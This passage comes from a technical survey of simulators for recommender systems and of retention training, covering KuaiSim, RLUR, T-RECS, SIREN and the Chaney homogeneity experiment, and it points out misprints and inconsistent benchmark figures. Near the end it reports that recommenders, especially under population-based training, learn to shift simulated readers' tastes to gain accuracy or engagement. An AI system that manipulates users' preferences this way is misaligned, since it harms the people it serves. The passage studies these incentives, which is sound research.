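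It is hard to tell which recommendations brought a user back because a return visit, unlike a click, follows a whole session rather than one item. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a session contains one relevant and one irrelevant item. The user returns because of the relevant item, but the retention signal assigns equal credit to both.

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, compare improving retention to playing Go, where it is unclear how each move contributed to the result. They add that much of the variation in when users return has nothing to do with the recommender. News events and weekends affect when people open the app, and heavy users come back soon whatever they saw last time. Users also usually return several hours later, and by then the recommender may have changed.

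### One step in KuaiSim

*KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the simulated user into three modules, one each for immediate responses, departures and returns. At each step, the recommender sends a slate of items and the response module simulates how the user responds.

A transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, encodes the user's profile and recent history as a list of numbers. The simulator joins this list to the profile and treats the result as the user's true state. A second network turns the state into a set of weights for each kind of behaviour, such as clicking, liking, commenting or forwarding. The simulator combines these weights with an item's features to calculate the likelihood of each behaviour, then subtracts a penalty if the item closely resembles others on the slate. It then draws the responses at random, so a user can click a video, like it and forward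 it in the same step.

KuaiSim's reward adds one point for each of six positive behaviours and subtracts one for "hate", so it ranges from −1 to 6. The simulator then adds the slate and the responses to the user's history, which the transformer reads at the next step, so recommendations influence later behaviour. As with other simulators learned from logs, responses may depend on history because it gives the model better information about a fixed taste, rather than because the taste has changed.

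### A patience rule with the wrong sign

Each KuaiSim user starts a session with a stock of patience, and leaves when it falls to a threshold. Zhao and colleagues explain that poor recommendations use up patience faster. Their printed algorithm does the opposite:

new patience = old patience − immediate reward

Suppose patience starts at 20 and the threshold is 1. Under the printed rule, a user would leave after 38 steps if each slate earned a reward of 0.5, but after only 19 if each earned 1. A user who hated everything would gain patience at every step and never leave. Total reward would be about 19 in every ordinary session, so most recommenders would get nearly the same score.

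The published results don't look like that. Zhao and colleagues tested five reinforcement learning methods on whole sessions, and total reward ranged from 8.4 to 10.2. The methods with higher rewards per step also had longer sessions, as the written description implies. A rule under which patience starts at 20 and falls by 2 minus the reward would reproduce the session lengths almost exactly:

| Method | Average reward per step | Reported session length | Length under "2 minus reward" |
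|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.595 | 14.02 | 14.0 |
| SA2C | 0.625 | 14.34 | 14.3 |
| TD3 | 0.648 | 14.63 | 14.5 |
| DDPG | 0.684 | 14.89 | 14.9 |
| HAC | 0.690 | 14.98 | 15.0 |

(The last column divides 19 by the average loss of patience and adds half a step, because patience usually overshoots the threshold.) Other rules might also fit, but the printed one can't, so it is probably a misprint. Anyone who reimplements KuaiSim from the paper would build simulated users who leave because they are enjoying the session. It is worth checking how the released code updates patience before relying on any result about session length.

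*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) replaces the leave module with a simpler one. In one setting, patience falls by 1 after a set of items that gets at least one positive response, and by 2 after a set that gets none. In another, it falls by 0.4 and 2, respectively. If patience starts at 20, sessions last 10 to 20 steps in the first setting and 10 to 48 in the second. On film data, several recommenders reached the 48-step ceiling, so session length could not be used to rank them.

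### When the user comes back

After a user leaves, KuaiSim computes the probability p that they return the next day:

p = personal term + λ₁ × reward + λ₂ × global term

The personal term accounts for some people using the app daily and others rarely, and a neural network computes it from the user's state. Zhao and colleagues tune the global term so that return times across all users match the logs. The middle term makes a user more likely to return after a better response. In the appendix to *KuaiSim*, λ₁ is 0.5 and λ₂ is 0.75.

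The simulator then draws the return time from a geometric distribution, which applies the same probability afresh each day. The chance of returning on day d is

(1 − p)^(d−1) × p,

and the average return time is 1/p days. If p is 0.60, the user returns after 1.67 days on average. Suppose the recommender raises the reward by 0.1. With λ₁ at 0.5, p goes up to 0.65 and the average falls to 1.54 days, or nearly 8 per cent less. The share of users still away after three days falls from 6.4 to 4.3 per cent.

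KuaiSim caps return times at ten days because longer gaps are very rare in the logs. The cap makes no practical difference for a user with p at 0.60, but for a user with p at 0.10 it lowers the average from 10 days to about 6.5, if every later return counts as day ten. Zhao and colleagues mention that some real users come back only after several weeks, and the simulator can't represent them.

KuaiSim also can't represent users who quit for good, so a recommender in the simulator can't benefit from driving away hard-to-predict users, the strategy that Krueger and colleagues warned about.

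The formula uses the reward for the last slate before the user leaves, so a recommender that could predict when the user's patience was about to run out would benefit from saving its best items for then. The formula can also give a probability far above 1, since a reward of 6 adds 3 to it, so a working version needs some limit that is missing from the printed algorithm.

### How RLUR trains for return visits

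RLUR, the method Cai and colleagues developed at Kuaishou, tries to minimise the total time users spend away over many sessions. Kuaishou already has models that predict watch time, likes, comments and other responses to each video. At each request, RLUR sets eight weights between 0 and 4, which the system uses to combine these predictions into one score per video. The user gets the six videos with the highest scores.

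RLUR, unusually, applies its discount factor of 0.95 only when one session ends and the next begins. Discounting at every request would reduce the weight of the next return time to 36 per cent after a session of 20 requests, instead of the 95 per cent it keeps under RLUR.

RLUR divides each return time by a predicted return time for that session to reduce the noise from outside events. To make the prediction, a model estimates the chance that the user will return before a cut-off, set at the 60th percentile of return times. For example, if the cut-off is two days and the model gives a 30 per cent chance of returning before it, the expected return time is at least 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 days, and RLUR uses this lower bound as its prediction. A user who returns after 2.8 days scores 2, and one who returns after 0.7 days scores 0.5. RLUR caps these scores at 3. It also trains separate policies for very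 active and less active users, so that the habits of heavy users don't dominate.

These steps do not solve the problem of delay. RLUR partly addresses it by also rewarding immediate engagement, on the grounds that engagement and return are positively correlated. The policy's training objective weights the estimates of return time and immediate reward equally. The immediate reward also includes a bonus for reaching unfamiliar user states.

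Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR in a simulator built from KuaiRand, a public dataset of Kuaishou logs. They compared it with TD3, a general reinforcement learning method, and with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which tries many settings, keeps the best and searches near them. Average return time was 2.036 days under CEM, 2.009 under TD3 and 1.892 under RLUR. It was 2.001 days under a stripped-down RLUR that considered only the current session's return time, and 1.961 under one that also considered later sessions. Planning across sessions shortened return time, but RLUR's other techniques shortened it more.

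In a live test, users given RLUR opened the app more often than users given CEM, and the difference settled at 0.450 per cent after about 100 days. RLUR also raised daily users by 0.2 per cent, next-day retention by 0.053 per cent and seven-day retention by 0.063 per cent. These gains are small, but Cai and colleagues say that even a 0.01 per cent change in retention is statistically significant at Kuaishou's scale. Kuaishou has since launched RLUR fully.

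The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply for 20. Cai and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the training works. A gradual change in the users could produce a similar curve, and they report no measure that would distinguish between these explanations.

### One benchmark, three sets of scores

KuaiSim's retention benchmark covers the same three methods, but its scores are much higher. The project's guide, *Online simulator for RL-based recommendation*, repeats the figures from the KuaiSim paper. Liu and colleagues later tested a new method, GFN4Retention, in KuaiSim's retention simulator and got a third set of scores.

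| Method | Cai and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 days | 3.573 days | 1.889 days |
| TD3 | 2.009 days | 3.556 days | 2.382 days |
| RLUR | 1.892 days | 3.481 days | 1.786 days |
| GFN4Retention | – | – | 1.496 days |

All three studies used KuaiRand, so the differences must come from how the researchers built or configured the simulators and recommenders. Cai and colleagues, for instance, describe a return module that predicts a probability for each of the ten days, without a geometric formula. The KuaiSim paper also gives conflicting return times for a test of different settings, with 2.2 to 2.3 days in the text but 3.55 to 3.85 in the accompanying chart.

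RLUR beats CEM and TD3 in every column, which is some evidence that its advantage is real. The ranking of CEM and TD3 is less consistent, with TD3 slightly better in two studies, but its users staying away 26 per cent longer than CEM's in the third. A return time of 1.9 days therefore means little unless it is compared with return times from the same simulator with the same settings.

GFN4Retention treats a session as a path through a series of user states, and learns to produce each path with a probability proportional to its reward. That reward is

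R × exp(α × total immediate reward),

where R is higher when the user returns sooner and α sets the importance of immediate responses. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on R alone. Its click rate fell by 45 per cent, and its return time, the one thing it was supposed to improve, got 4.7 per cent worse.

One conclusion drawn from KuaiSim is that retention alone is not enough to capture what users like. That may be true of real people, but KuaiSim is weak evidence for it because the designers had already made immediate reward one of the causes of return. The result could also mean only that a frequent signal is easier to learn from than a rare one.

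On a live video platform, GFN4Retention raised next-day retention by 0.015 per cent in one ranking stage. The 0.002 per cent gain in a second stage was not statistically significant. Retention rose more among less active users, by 0.069 and 0.056 per cent in the two stages respectively. Watch time, which Liu and colleagues included as the immediate reward, rose by 0.558 and 0.224 per cent.

### Sim2Rec and the risk of a wrong simulator

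A recommender trained in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In *Sim2Rec*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this by training one policy on many simulators. They worked with the ride-hailing company DiDi, where the recommender's users are drivers and the recommendations are programmes of tasks, such as going to a particular area.

Chen and colleagues fit a set of simulators to different parts of DiDi's data, with different training settings, so each one models driver behaviour slightly differently. They train the policy on drivers from all the simulators. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, uses each driver's responses to estimate what kind of driver they are. Another network summarises the behaviour of all drivers in the same city, because demand differs so much between cities that one driver's record is not very informative by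 itself. The policy then chooses a programme to suit the estimate. It should be able to adapt to real drivers in the same way, provided that they resemble some of the simulated ones.

Several further rules keep the policy away from situations where the simulators are likely to be wrong:

- It loses reward wherever the simulators disagree with one another.
- Simulated runs start from real logged states and stay short, so that errors don't build up.
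- Chen and colleagues discard runs that contradict common knowledge, such as demand rising when prices rise.
- If the policy tries an action outside the range that a driver has received before, the run ends with the lowest possible reward.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on RecSim's version of Choc-Kale, with chocolate's appeal set to 14 in the "real" environment. The training simulators covered values from 6 to 22 but left out those closest to 14, so the test users differed from any in training. The team reports significant improvements both in this test and at DiDi.

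Sim2Rec doesn't model return visits. Its "long-term engagement" is the sum of immediate engagement over a session, and Chen and colleagues leave out delayed measures to keep the problem simple. The method's safeguards discourage actions unlike those in the logs, which is sensible for deployment but awkward for studying manipulation. A strategy for changing people's tastes might consist of such actions, and a policy trained this way would rarely take them.

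### What the evidence says about realism

Zhao and colleagues rebuilt four other simulators on the KuaiRand data and compared them with KuaiSim. They used AUC to measure how well each simulator predicts clicks. AUC is the probability that the simulator scores a randomly chosen clicked item higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Simulator | Click AUC | Reward per session |
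|---|---|---|
| KuaiSim | 0.7234 | 10.08 |
| RL4RS | 0.6929 | 9.24 |
| Virtual Taobao | 0.6866 | 9.57 |
| RecSim | 0.6842 | 9.35 |
| RecoGym | 0.6729 | 7.19 |

The AUC column is evidence of a better fit, but only for clicks. KuaiRand also has an advantage over ordinary logs because Kuaishou inserted more than a million randomly chosen videos into people's feeds. The old recommender didn't choose who saw those videos, so responses to them are a less biased measure of what people like. But the recommender still chose the rest of each feed, and the data contain no long runs of random videos that would show how people change.

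Zhao and colleagues trained the same method, DDPG, with each simulator and count the higher value in the reward column in KuaiSim's favour. But if each recommender earned its reward in the simulator it was trained in, the comparison favours simulators whose users give reward more readily, and a simulator whose users clicked everything would come first. If all the recommenders earned their reward in KuaiSim, the one trained there had an advantage.

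Si and Wei inspected the simulator and found that clicks varied little from one user to another, while likes depended more on the user's preferences. An average AUC can hide this weakness. If everyone clicks on much the same videos, a recommender can get plenty of clicks without learning anyone's tastes, and changing those tastes would probably make little difference to its clicks.

The return module has had less testing. Its geometric distribution matches the overall pattern in the logs, but that doesn't establish whether better recommendations bring people back sooner. In the simulator, this effect depends on λ₁, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.5. If the average reward is 0.65, the λ₁ term adds about 0.33 to the probability of return on average. Another simulator could set λ₁ to 0, add 0.33 to everybody's probability and produce much the same overall pattern, but the last slate's reward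 would then have no effect on retention. We therefore can't tell which version is right from the distribution of return times in the logs.

Live results suggest that the simulated effect is too strong. In the simulator used by Cai and colleagues, replacing CEM with RLUR shortened return times enough to produce about 7.6 per cent more visits. In the live test, the same change increased app openings by 0.45 per cent. The measures differ because each simulated KuaiRand session covers a day's activity, while real people open the app several times a day, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

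The survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes simulators in which satisfaction and fatigue influence whether a user continues or leaves. *UserArena* (2026) tests simulated shoppers against several visits by the same real person, in chronological order. This is a stricter test than predicting isolated clicks, because a simulator has to match the same person's behavior across visits.

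### Is retention a safer goal?

In KuaiSim, a click the user regrets counts the same as any other, so it raises the probability of return if it happens on the last slate. This undermines the hope behind rewarding a recommender for retention, which is that people won't come back to a service that treats them badly, so the recommender would avoid clickbait. Only the personal term could counteract the effect of such clicks, if its network had learned from the logs that people with a history of clickbait take longer to come back.

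That network could also repeat the error in the earlier tent example by treating content that heavy users happen to watch as a cause of frequent returns. A recommender would then gain by showing this content to everyone.

Retention also does not remove the incentive in the earlier two-topic example. There, engagement with topic B rises from 0.4 to 0.9 after three showings, while engagement with topic A stays at 0.5. Suppose the user sees one item per visit, and the probability of returning the next day is 0.35 plus half the engagement. On average, a user who sees A returns after 1.67 days, while a user who sees B returns after 1.82 days at first and after 1.25 days once their taste has changed.

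Over ten visits, the user spends 16.7 days away if always shown A and 14.2 days if always shown B. A recommender that minimises time away will therefore change the user's taste if it plans over at least five visits. Return time is another measure of engagement here and gives no separate information about whether the user is better off.

Training for retention may even strengthen the incentive, because it requires a longer horizon. With a discount factor of 0.95 per session, RLUR gives substantial weight to about the next 20 sessions. At 20 requests per session, that is 400 requests, long enough to benefit from changes in taste that a recommender planning over a single session would ignore.

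A simulator could model regret that makes users less likely to return even when they click. Retention would then reflect regret that clicks don't capture, so training a recommender on retention would discourage clickbait. But a user who has come to prefer topic B wouldn't regret seeing it, judging by their new preferences. They would enjoy it and come back sooner, so training on retention would still reward the recommender for changing users' preferences.

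## What do agent-based toolkits show about effects on a whole population?

In KuaiSim and similar environments, a recommender learns to earn reward from individual users. In agent-based toolkits, many simulated users share one recommender, which is retrained on all their choices. Researchers can then measure effects on the whole population, such as how similar users' consumption becomes. In a widely cited experiment of this kind, users' consumption became more similar even though their tastes did not change and the recommenders did not plan ahead. An undesirable effect on society is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a recommender has an incentive to manipulate people.

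### One recommender for everyone

An agent-based model simulates many individuals who affect one another according to set rules, so researchers can look for patterns that nobody programmed in. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation is an early example. The method suits recommenders because one person's choices can alter what the recommender shows to everyone else. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), simulations of recommenders usually examine populations, while simulations of search engines typically examine individual users.

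Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) introduced *T-RECS*, a Python toolkit for simulating how recommender systems affect a whole population. They reviewed 15 earlier simulations and found that 12 ran on software written for a single study, and that there was little agreement on how to measure even common ideas such as filter bubbles.

A T-RECS simulation has users, items, a recommender, a set of metrics and, optionally, creators who add new items. Each step follows much the same loop as in RecSim. The recommender predicts how much each user would like each item and usually shows the items with the highest predictions. Researchers can mix in random items to represent things people find for themselves. Each user picks one item, and the recommender adds everyone's choices to its records and may retrain on them before the next step.

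The ready-made recommenders make predictions in different ways. A popularity recommender ranks items by how many people have consumed them, and content filtering looks for items with attributes the user has chosen before. Social filtering uses the choices of a user's contacts. Matrix factorisation infers hidden features that explain which users consumed which items.

T-RECS stores simulated users' actual preferences separately from the recommender's estimates of them, and can save either at every step. An experimenter can therefore check whether the users' preferences changed or only the recommender's estimates did.

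### Drift as an added step

The preferences of simulated users in T-RECS can change, but apparently not by default. Lucherini and colleagues describe preference drift as an extra step for researchers who choose to model it, and the minimal example in the project's code repository, *t-recs*, runs a simulation without any drift setting.

With drift switched on, the toolkit rotates a user's preferences towards the attributes of the item they have just picked. The method is called spherical linear interpolation. If the user u and the item i are vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them, and each choice closes a fraction t of that angle, the new preferences are

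u′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) · u + sin(tθ) · i] / sin θ.

Suppose a user likes only rock, so their preference vector is at 90 degrees to a pure jazz track, and each jazz track they choose closes a tenth of the remaining angle. After six jazz tracks, the vector is 48 degrees from jazz and the user still slightly prefers rock. After the seventh, it is 43 degrees away and the user prefers jazz. Rotation keeps the vector's length the same, so the user's liking for rock shrinks as their liking for jazz grows.

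By default, every T-RECS user picks one item at each step. With drift on, a recommender could therefore turn a rock fan into a jazz fan by showing them only jazz, whereas a SARDINE user could ignore the unfamiliar tracks. But the standard T-RECS recommenders are not designed to induce such preference shifts, and Thantu's student report on T-RECS describes the default one as myopic. To test whether a recommender would exploit these shifts, a researcher would have to add a long-horizon policy.

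### A feedback loop with fixed tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied what happens when a recommender learns from choices it has already influenced. Such a recommender can treat the effect of its own recommendations as people's preferences, a problem they call algorithmic confounding.

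Their 100 simulated users have fixed preferences over 20 attributes. The match between a user's preferences and an item's attributes determines the item's utility, a number between 0 and 1, and users know about 98 per cent of that utility before they choose. Ten new items arrive at each step. Every user then consumes exactly one item that they haven't had before, the one with the highest value of

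known utility × rank^(−0.8),

where rank is the item's place in the list. An item in second place keeps 57 per cent of its appeal, and one in tenth place keeps 16 per cent. Users will therefore take the first item over the tenth unless they expect to value the tenth more than six times as much.

This rule can make people with different tastes behave alike. Suppose a folk fan and a metal fan each value a favourite album in their own genre at 0.40 and the same current hit at 0.30. If the recommender puts the hit first and each fan's favourite second, the favourites count for only 0.23, so both fans pick the hit and get a quarter less utility than their favourite would have given them. The next round of training includes two more plays of the hit and none of either favourite, so a popularity recommender will rank the hit higher for everyone else.

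Chaney and colleagues tested the four kinds of recommender described above, along with a random one and an "ideal" one that ranks items by their true utility to each user. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps of random recommendations, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, they trained after ten steps and again at every one of the remaining 90. (The paper also gives each simulation 1,000 steps, but both schedules add up to 100. The larger number may be the count of items, since ten arrive at each step.)

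Chaney and colleagues measured homogeneity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. Two users who have each consumed 50 items, ten in common, score 10/90, or 0.11. The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender rated as most similar, then compared the pair's score with the same pair's score under the ideal recommender. People with similar tastes should share some items, so only the excess over the ideal score counts as unwanted homogeneity.

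When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more similar than they did under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more similar than the ideal one did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, the popularity recommender homogenised them most and content filtering least. Users who lost more utility also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that people with unusual tastes may suffer most of the harm. The results are averages over ten simulated populations, and the paper shows the sizes of the effects only in charts.

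Population measures other than homogeneity can give different results. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally similar, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items. In its review of experiments with real users, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that individual variety and overall concentration can rise together. Suppose 100 people each listen to five artists whom nobody else plays, and a recommender adds the same five stars to everyone's list. Each person now hears twice as many artists, but if they play them all equally, five of the 505 artists account for half of all listening.

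### Repeating the experiment in T-RECS

Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt the Chaney experiment from its published description and ran each recommender 400 times under each training schedule. They found the same general pattern, with repeated training homogenising users much more than single training and the random recommender doing about as well as the ideal one. This pattern therefore doesn't depend on the ten populations that Chaney and colleagues happened to draw.

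The replication is less independent than it sounds. The description left open some details that affected the results, such as whether a new item stays on a user's list after its first appearance. Lucherini and colleagues tried many possible readings and chose the one that came closest to the original results, so some agreement was guaranteed. The readings they rejected would help show how fragile the effect is.

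### Homogeneity without a manipulation incentive

In the Chaney experiment, no recommender could have gained anything by manipulating users. The users' preferences couldn't change, and each user consumed one item per step whatever the recommender showed, so 100 users would produce 10,000 clicks over 100 steps with any recommender. The users' choices still became too similar, because the recommenders kept fitting their models to choices they had already influenced.

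Such a feedback effect has a different cause from a manipulation incentive, so it needs a different remedy. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to correct for the recommender's influence, and found that this could raise utility and reduce homogeneity at the same time. Better data wouldn't remove the manipulation incentive in the earlier two-topic example, but a shorter planning horizon would. Shortening the horizon can't prevent the homogeneity in the Chaney experiment, because those recommenders don't plan at all.

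A recommender can also manipulate people without making them more alike. Suppose everyone prefers topic A, and a long-horizon recommender shifts half of them to topic B and half to topic C because both bring more engagement than A. The average overlap between users would fall, and a researcher who tracked only homogeneity might see this as an improvement, even though the recommender had changed everyone's tastes.

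Retraining could create an incentive if the operator ran several versions of a recommender and kept copying the one that got the most engagement, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied. The recommenders in the Chaney experiment don't compete this way, since each is only fitted to the choices made so far.

T-RECS also doesn't model the strategy of driving away users who are hard to predict, because it doesn't support adding or removing users during a simulation. Competing recommenders would give users somewhere else to go. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* lists established simulators and identifies SMORES as the only one that directly supports several competing recommenders and lets users choose among them.

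### Creators who narrow what they make

Lucherini and colleagues then extended the Chaney experiment by adding creators that respond to their audience. These creators change the kind of item they make, whereas the providers in RecSim NG make more or fewer items as demand changes. Each creator starts out almost equally likely to make any kind of item. After every step, it becomes more likely to make items like those of its own that users have just consumed.

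The researchers ran 200 trials of 500 steps for each of six recommenders. They measured each creator's range by entropy, which is high for someone who makes many kinds of item and low for a specialist. Average entropy fell under all six recommenders, including the random one, and fell most under popularity and social filtering. As with the urn in the earlier tent example, each success makes a creator more likely to make another item of the same kind. A recommender can speed up this narrowing, but it happens even when the recommender doesn't favour any kind of item.

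The effect on users is less clear. Lucherini and colleagues report that the average distance between the items that pairs of users consumed went up, and conclude that users became more alike. A greater distance would normally mean users became less alike, so either the reported direction or the conclusion must be wrong. Their discussion also describes the creators' narrowing as an increase in entropy, which contradicts their results.

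Another T-RECS study replicates work by Goel and colleagues on how posts spread on Twitter, using simulated networks of a million people and no recommender in the usual sense. Each person who shares a post may prompt their contacts to share it, and nobody shares it twice. In the setting that best matched Twitter, each share led to an average of about 0.5 more, so most posts soon stopped spreading. About one in a thousand still reached 100 people. In the original study, popular posts often reached many people through accounts with large followings. The shape of a social network alone can therefore concentrate attention on a few items, and a platform's popularity figures don't show how much its recommender contributed.

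### News readers who drift

*SIREN* (Bountouridis, Harambam and colleagues, 2019) simulates online news readers whose tastes change. It places each reader and article on a two-dimensional map of topics, built using 2,225 BBC articles, with both axes running from −1 to 1. Readers tend to choose articles close to their own position. They can find articles through their own interests, the editors' placement on the page or the recommender.

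After reading an article at distance d, a reader drifts towards it with probability exp(−d²/θ), where θ is about 0.1 for a typical reader. A reader who drifts moves 5 per cent of the way to the article.

| Distance to the article | Chance of drifting | Move if the reader drifts | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0045 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 0.010 | 0.0067 |
| 0.50 | 8% | 0.025 | 0.0021 |
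| 0.77 | 0.3% | 0.039 | 0.0001 |

The last row is the average distance between two BBC articles. An article that far away rarely moves a reader, and a very close one can move the reader only slightly. According to the formula, an article about 0.22 away moves the reader furthest on average. The best way for a recommender to lead a reader across the map would be a series of such intermediate steps, like the bridging items in SARDINE.

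In SIREN's default case study, 200 readers each read about six articles a day for 30 days. Bountouridis and colleagues set the recommender's influence so that readers chose about one recommended article for every five others, or about 30 of the 180 articles each reader read. If every article lay 0.2 away from the reader in the same direction, all 180 would move the reader by about 1.2, more than half the width of the map, but the 30 recommended articles alone would move the reader by only 0.2. Much of the drift in SIREN therefore probably comes from articles that readers find for themselves or see on the front page. Readers also start out spread evenly over the map while the articles cluster around five topics, so readers would tend to drift towards those clusters even without a recommender.

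Bountouridis and colleagues ran five recommenders with and without drift. With drift, UserKNN, which recommends what similar readers have read, became steadily better at getting people to read less popular articles, until it nearly matched the best recommenders. This improvement did not occur without drift. Their explanation is that drift brought readers closer together, which made it easier for UserKNN to find similar readers and recommend articles they would choose.

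UserKNN therefore did better because its audience had changed, which is one condition for an incentive to manipulate users. But it can't choose recommendations in order to change users, because it doesn't compare the long-term results of different recommendations.

In SIREN, most readers have a similar capacity to change. *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) instead lets users differ in their resistance to recommendations and their inertia. In the published version, a user moves from item to item in a random walk that the recommender can influence, and two metrics track how behaviour and consumption drift over time. These metrics can detect a recommender's influence, but the Chaney experiment suggests that drift in consumption may not reflect a change in taste.

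### Test users with no tastes at all

Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, argue in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* that modelling people accurately is at least as hard as building a good recommender, but that deliberately simple users can still reveal a recommender's tendencies. One of their test users picks from each slate at random, and another always takes the top item. Neither has any preferences, so if their consumption shifts systematically towards some kind of item, the recommender must be responsible.

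Yao and colleagues used these users to examine how recommenders, including a large production system with a catalogue of millions, favour popular items. Each user started with one random item as its history, which on average was more popular than half the catalogue. The first recommendation the random pickers chose was on average 33.5 percentile points more popular than that item. After 50 steps, they were consuming items at about the 83rd percentile of popularity.

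The popularity of the starting item made almost no difference to the popularity of the items users ended up with. Users who began with items around the 14th percentile of popularity finished at the 82nd, and those who began around the 88th finished at the 84th. But individual paths varied widely. Among users who picked at random, popularity rose after the first recommendation for 41 per cent, even though the average trend was slightly downward.

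The team also tested a simpler recommender on a public set of film ratings. Popularity again jumped at the first recommendation and then fell over 150 steps. Part of the fall may occur because the recommender never repeats a film and can run out of popular ones. Testing only the first recommendation would have missed the decline in both systems.

Yao and colleagues kept each recommender's learned parameters fixed during a run, although the recommender still updated its representation of the user after every choice. The jump in popularity therefore can't come from retraining on the simulated users' choices, the mechanism in the Chaney experiment. It also can't come from an induced preference shift, since these users have no preferences to change.

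Simple test users are easiest to justify when studying what a recommender might do to someone. The researchers give the example of a person who skips meals for dessert. It is worth knowing whether a food recommender would encourage that person, even if few people would ever behave this way. The same reasoning supports testing for manipulation with a user who has one changeable preference and is otherwise modeled crudely. But such a test can't measure how many real people would respond the same way.

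### Simulated listeners and real ones

Predicting effects on a real population requires a much more realistic simulation. *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) checked a simulation with the same kind of retraining loop against several years of real music listening. It simulated 1,262 real people, aged 12 to 25 at the start. Each simulated listener favoured genres they had heard often or recently, with the balance between the two based on six months of the real person's listening. The simulation then ran for four more years, with the recommender retrained every week.

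The match between simulated and real listening soon worsened. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of genres, the match for the 13-year-olds was 0.68 in the first four weeks, 0.58 after a year and 0.50 by the age of 17. Alternative music fell from 17.1 to 12.9 per cent of the new artists that the real teenagers took up, but stayed above 21 per cent in the simulation. The match declined at every age, although Ungruh and colleagues had expected children to be especially hard to simulate.

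The simulated listeners stayed closer to their initial tastes than real people did with one recommender and moved further away with another, but their match with real listening declined in both cases. The simulation left out friends, trends and music found outside the recommender, all of which can change what people listen to. Recommendations may also have caused some of the real change, but the listening records don't show how much.

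These results count against using a simulation like the Chaney experiment to forecast how much a recommender will change real people over several years, even if the simulated users closely matched those people at the start. They don't undermine the experiment itself, which compares recommenders on the same artificial users to isolate one mechanism.

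## Do recommenders trained for long-term engagement learn to change simulated users?

They often do, if the simulator's designer has set it up so that changing users increases the recommender's reward. AI safety researchers have built several small environments to study this. The designer specifies how recommendations change users and why changed users yield more reward, and the experiment tests whether a learning algorithm learns to exploit this. Some algorithms do, even when they weren't trained to optimize for anything beyond the next click.

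### News readers who become easier to predict

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Their simulator allows a news recommender to cause such a shift by changing what its readers want or which people use it.

It has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on an article. The simulator then updates that reader type's loyalty g, using its interest W in the top article:

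g ← g + 0.03 × W

It also adds 0.003 to that interest, then rescales all ten interests so that their squares add up to 1, which means one interest can grow only if others shrink. A reader type that starts with an interest of 0.32 in everything needs about 380 showings of one type of article for that interest to reach 0.9, and by then the other nine have each fallen to about 0.15.

Each type visits with a probability proportional to exp(g), where g is its loyalty. If a type's interest in the top article is always 1, its loyalty rises by 3 over 100 visits, which makes it 20 times as likely to visit as a type whose loyalty hasn't changed. Krueger and colleagues base the change in interests on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. They base the change in loyalty on self-selection, since people tend to use outlets that already suit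 them.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the reader's next click, and it is scored on accuracy, not long-term engagement. Influencing the reader can raise that score because a reader with one dominant interest is easier to predict than a reader with ten equal ones.

The click rule printed in the paper makes each click probability proportional to exp(W), so even a reader's favourite type of article would get at most about 24 per cent of their clicks. But the paper reports accuracies above 60 per cent, so the experiments must have used a different rule, one that concentrates clicks more heavily on the types a reader prefers.

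### Adding an outer loop

The main experiment compares ordinary training with the same training inside an outer loop of population-based training, described earlier. Twenty learners each work in their own copy of the environment, and the outer loop selects for accuracy every ten steps. Each learner is still trained only on the next click, but one that has made its readers more predictable scores higher on accuracy, so the outer loop copies its way of recommending to other learners.

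Over 20 trials, learners with the outer loop became accurate sooner. They also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

Greater accuracy explains some of this, because an accurate recommender keeps showing readers their favourite type of article, and each showing strengthens the preference. So Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with less change than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60 per cent, and more change when it was above. The extra change among accurate learners is better evidence that the outer loop selects for influence. The pattern held only when loyalty changed faster than interests.

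A simpler test isolates the mechanism by having a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so a learner meant to maximise only the current reward should always defect. REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 almost always defected, but learners often cooperated when trained with an outer loop and a large population.

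Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs from a particular starting point. It usually repeated its last move, so it was often cooperating again when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrived. It then overestimated the immediate value of cooperating. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee a myopic policy, and experimenters who use such a learner as a harmless control should check how it behaves.

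Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner leaves before it can benefit from the changes it has caused. This "context swapping" worked in the simple tests but not in the news environment.

### How much drift comes from the incentive?

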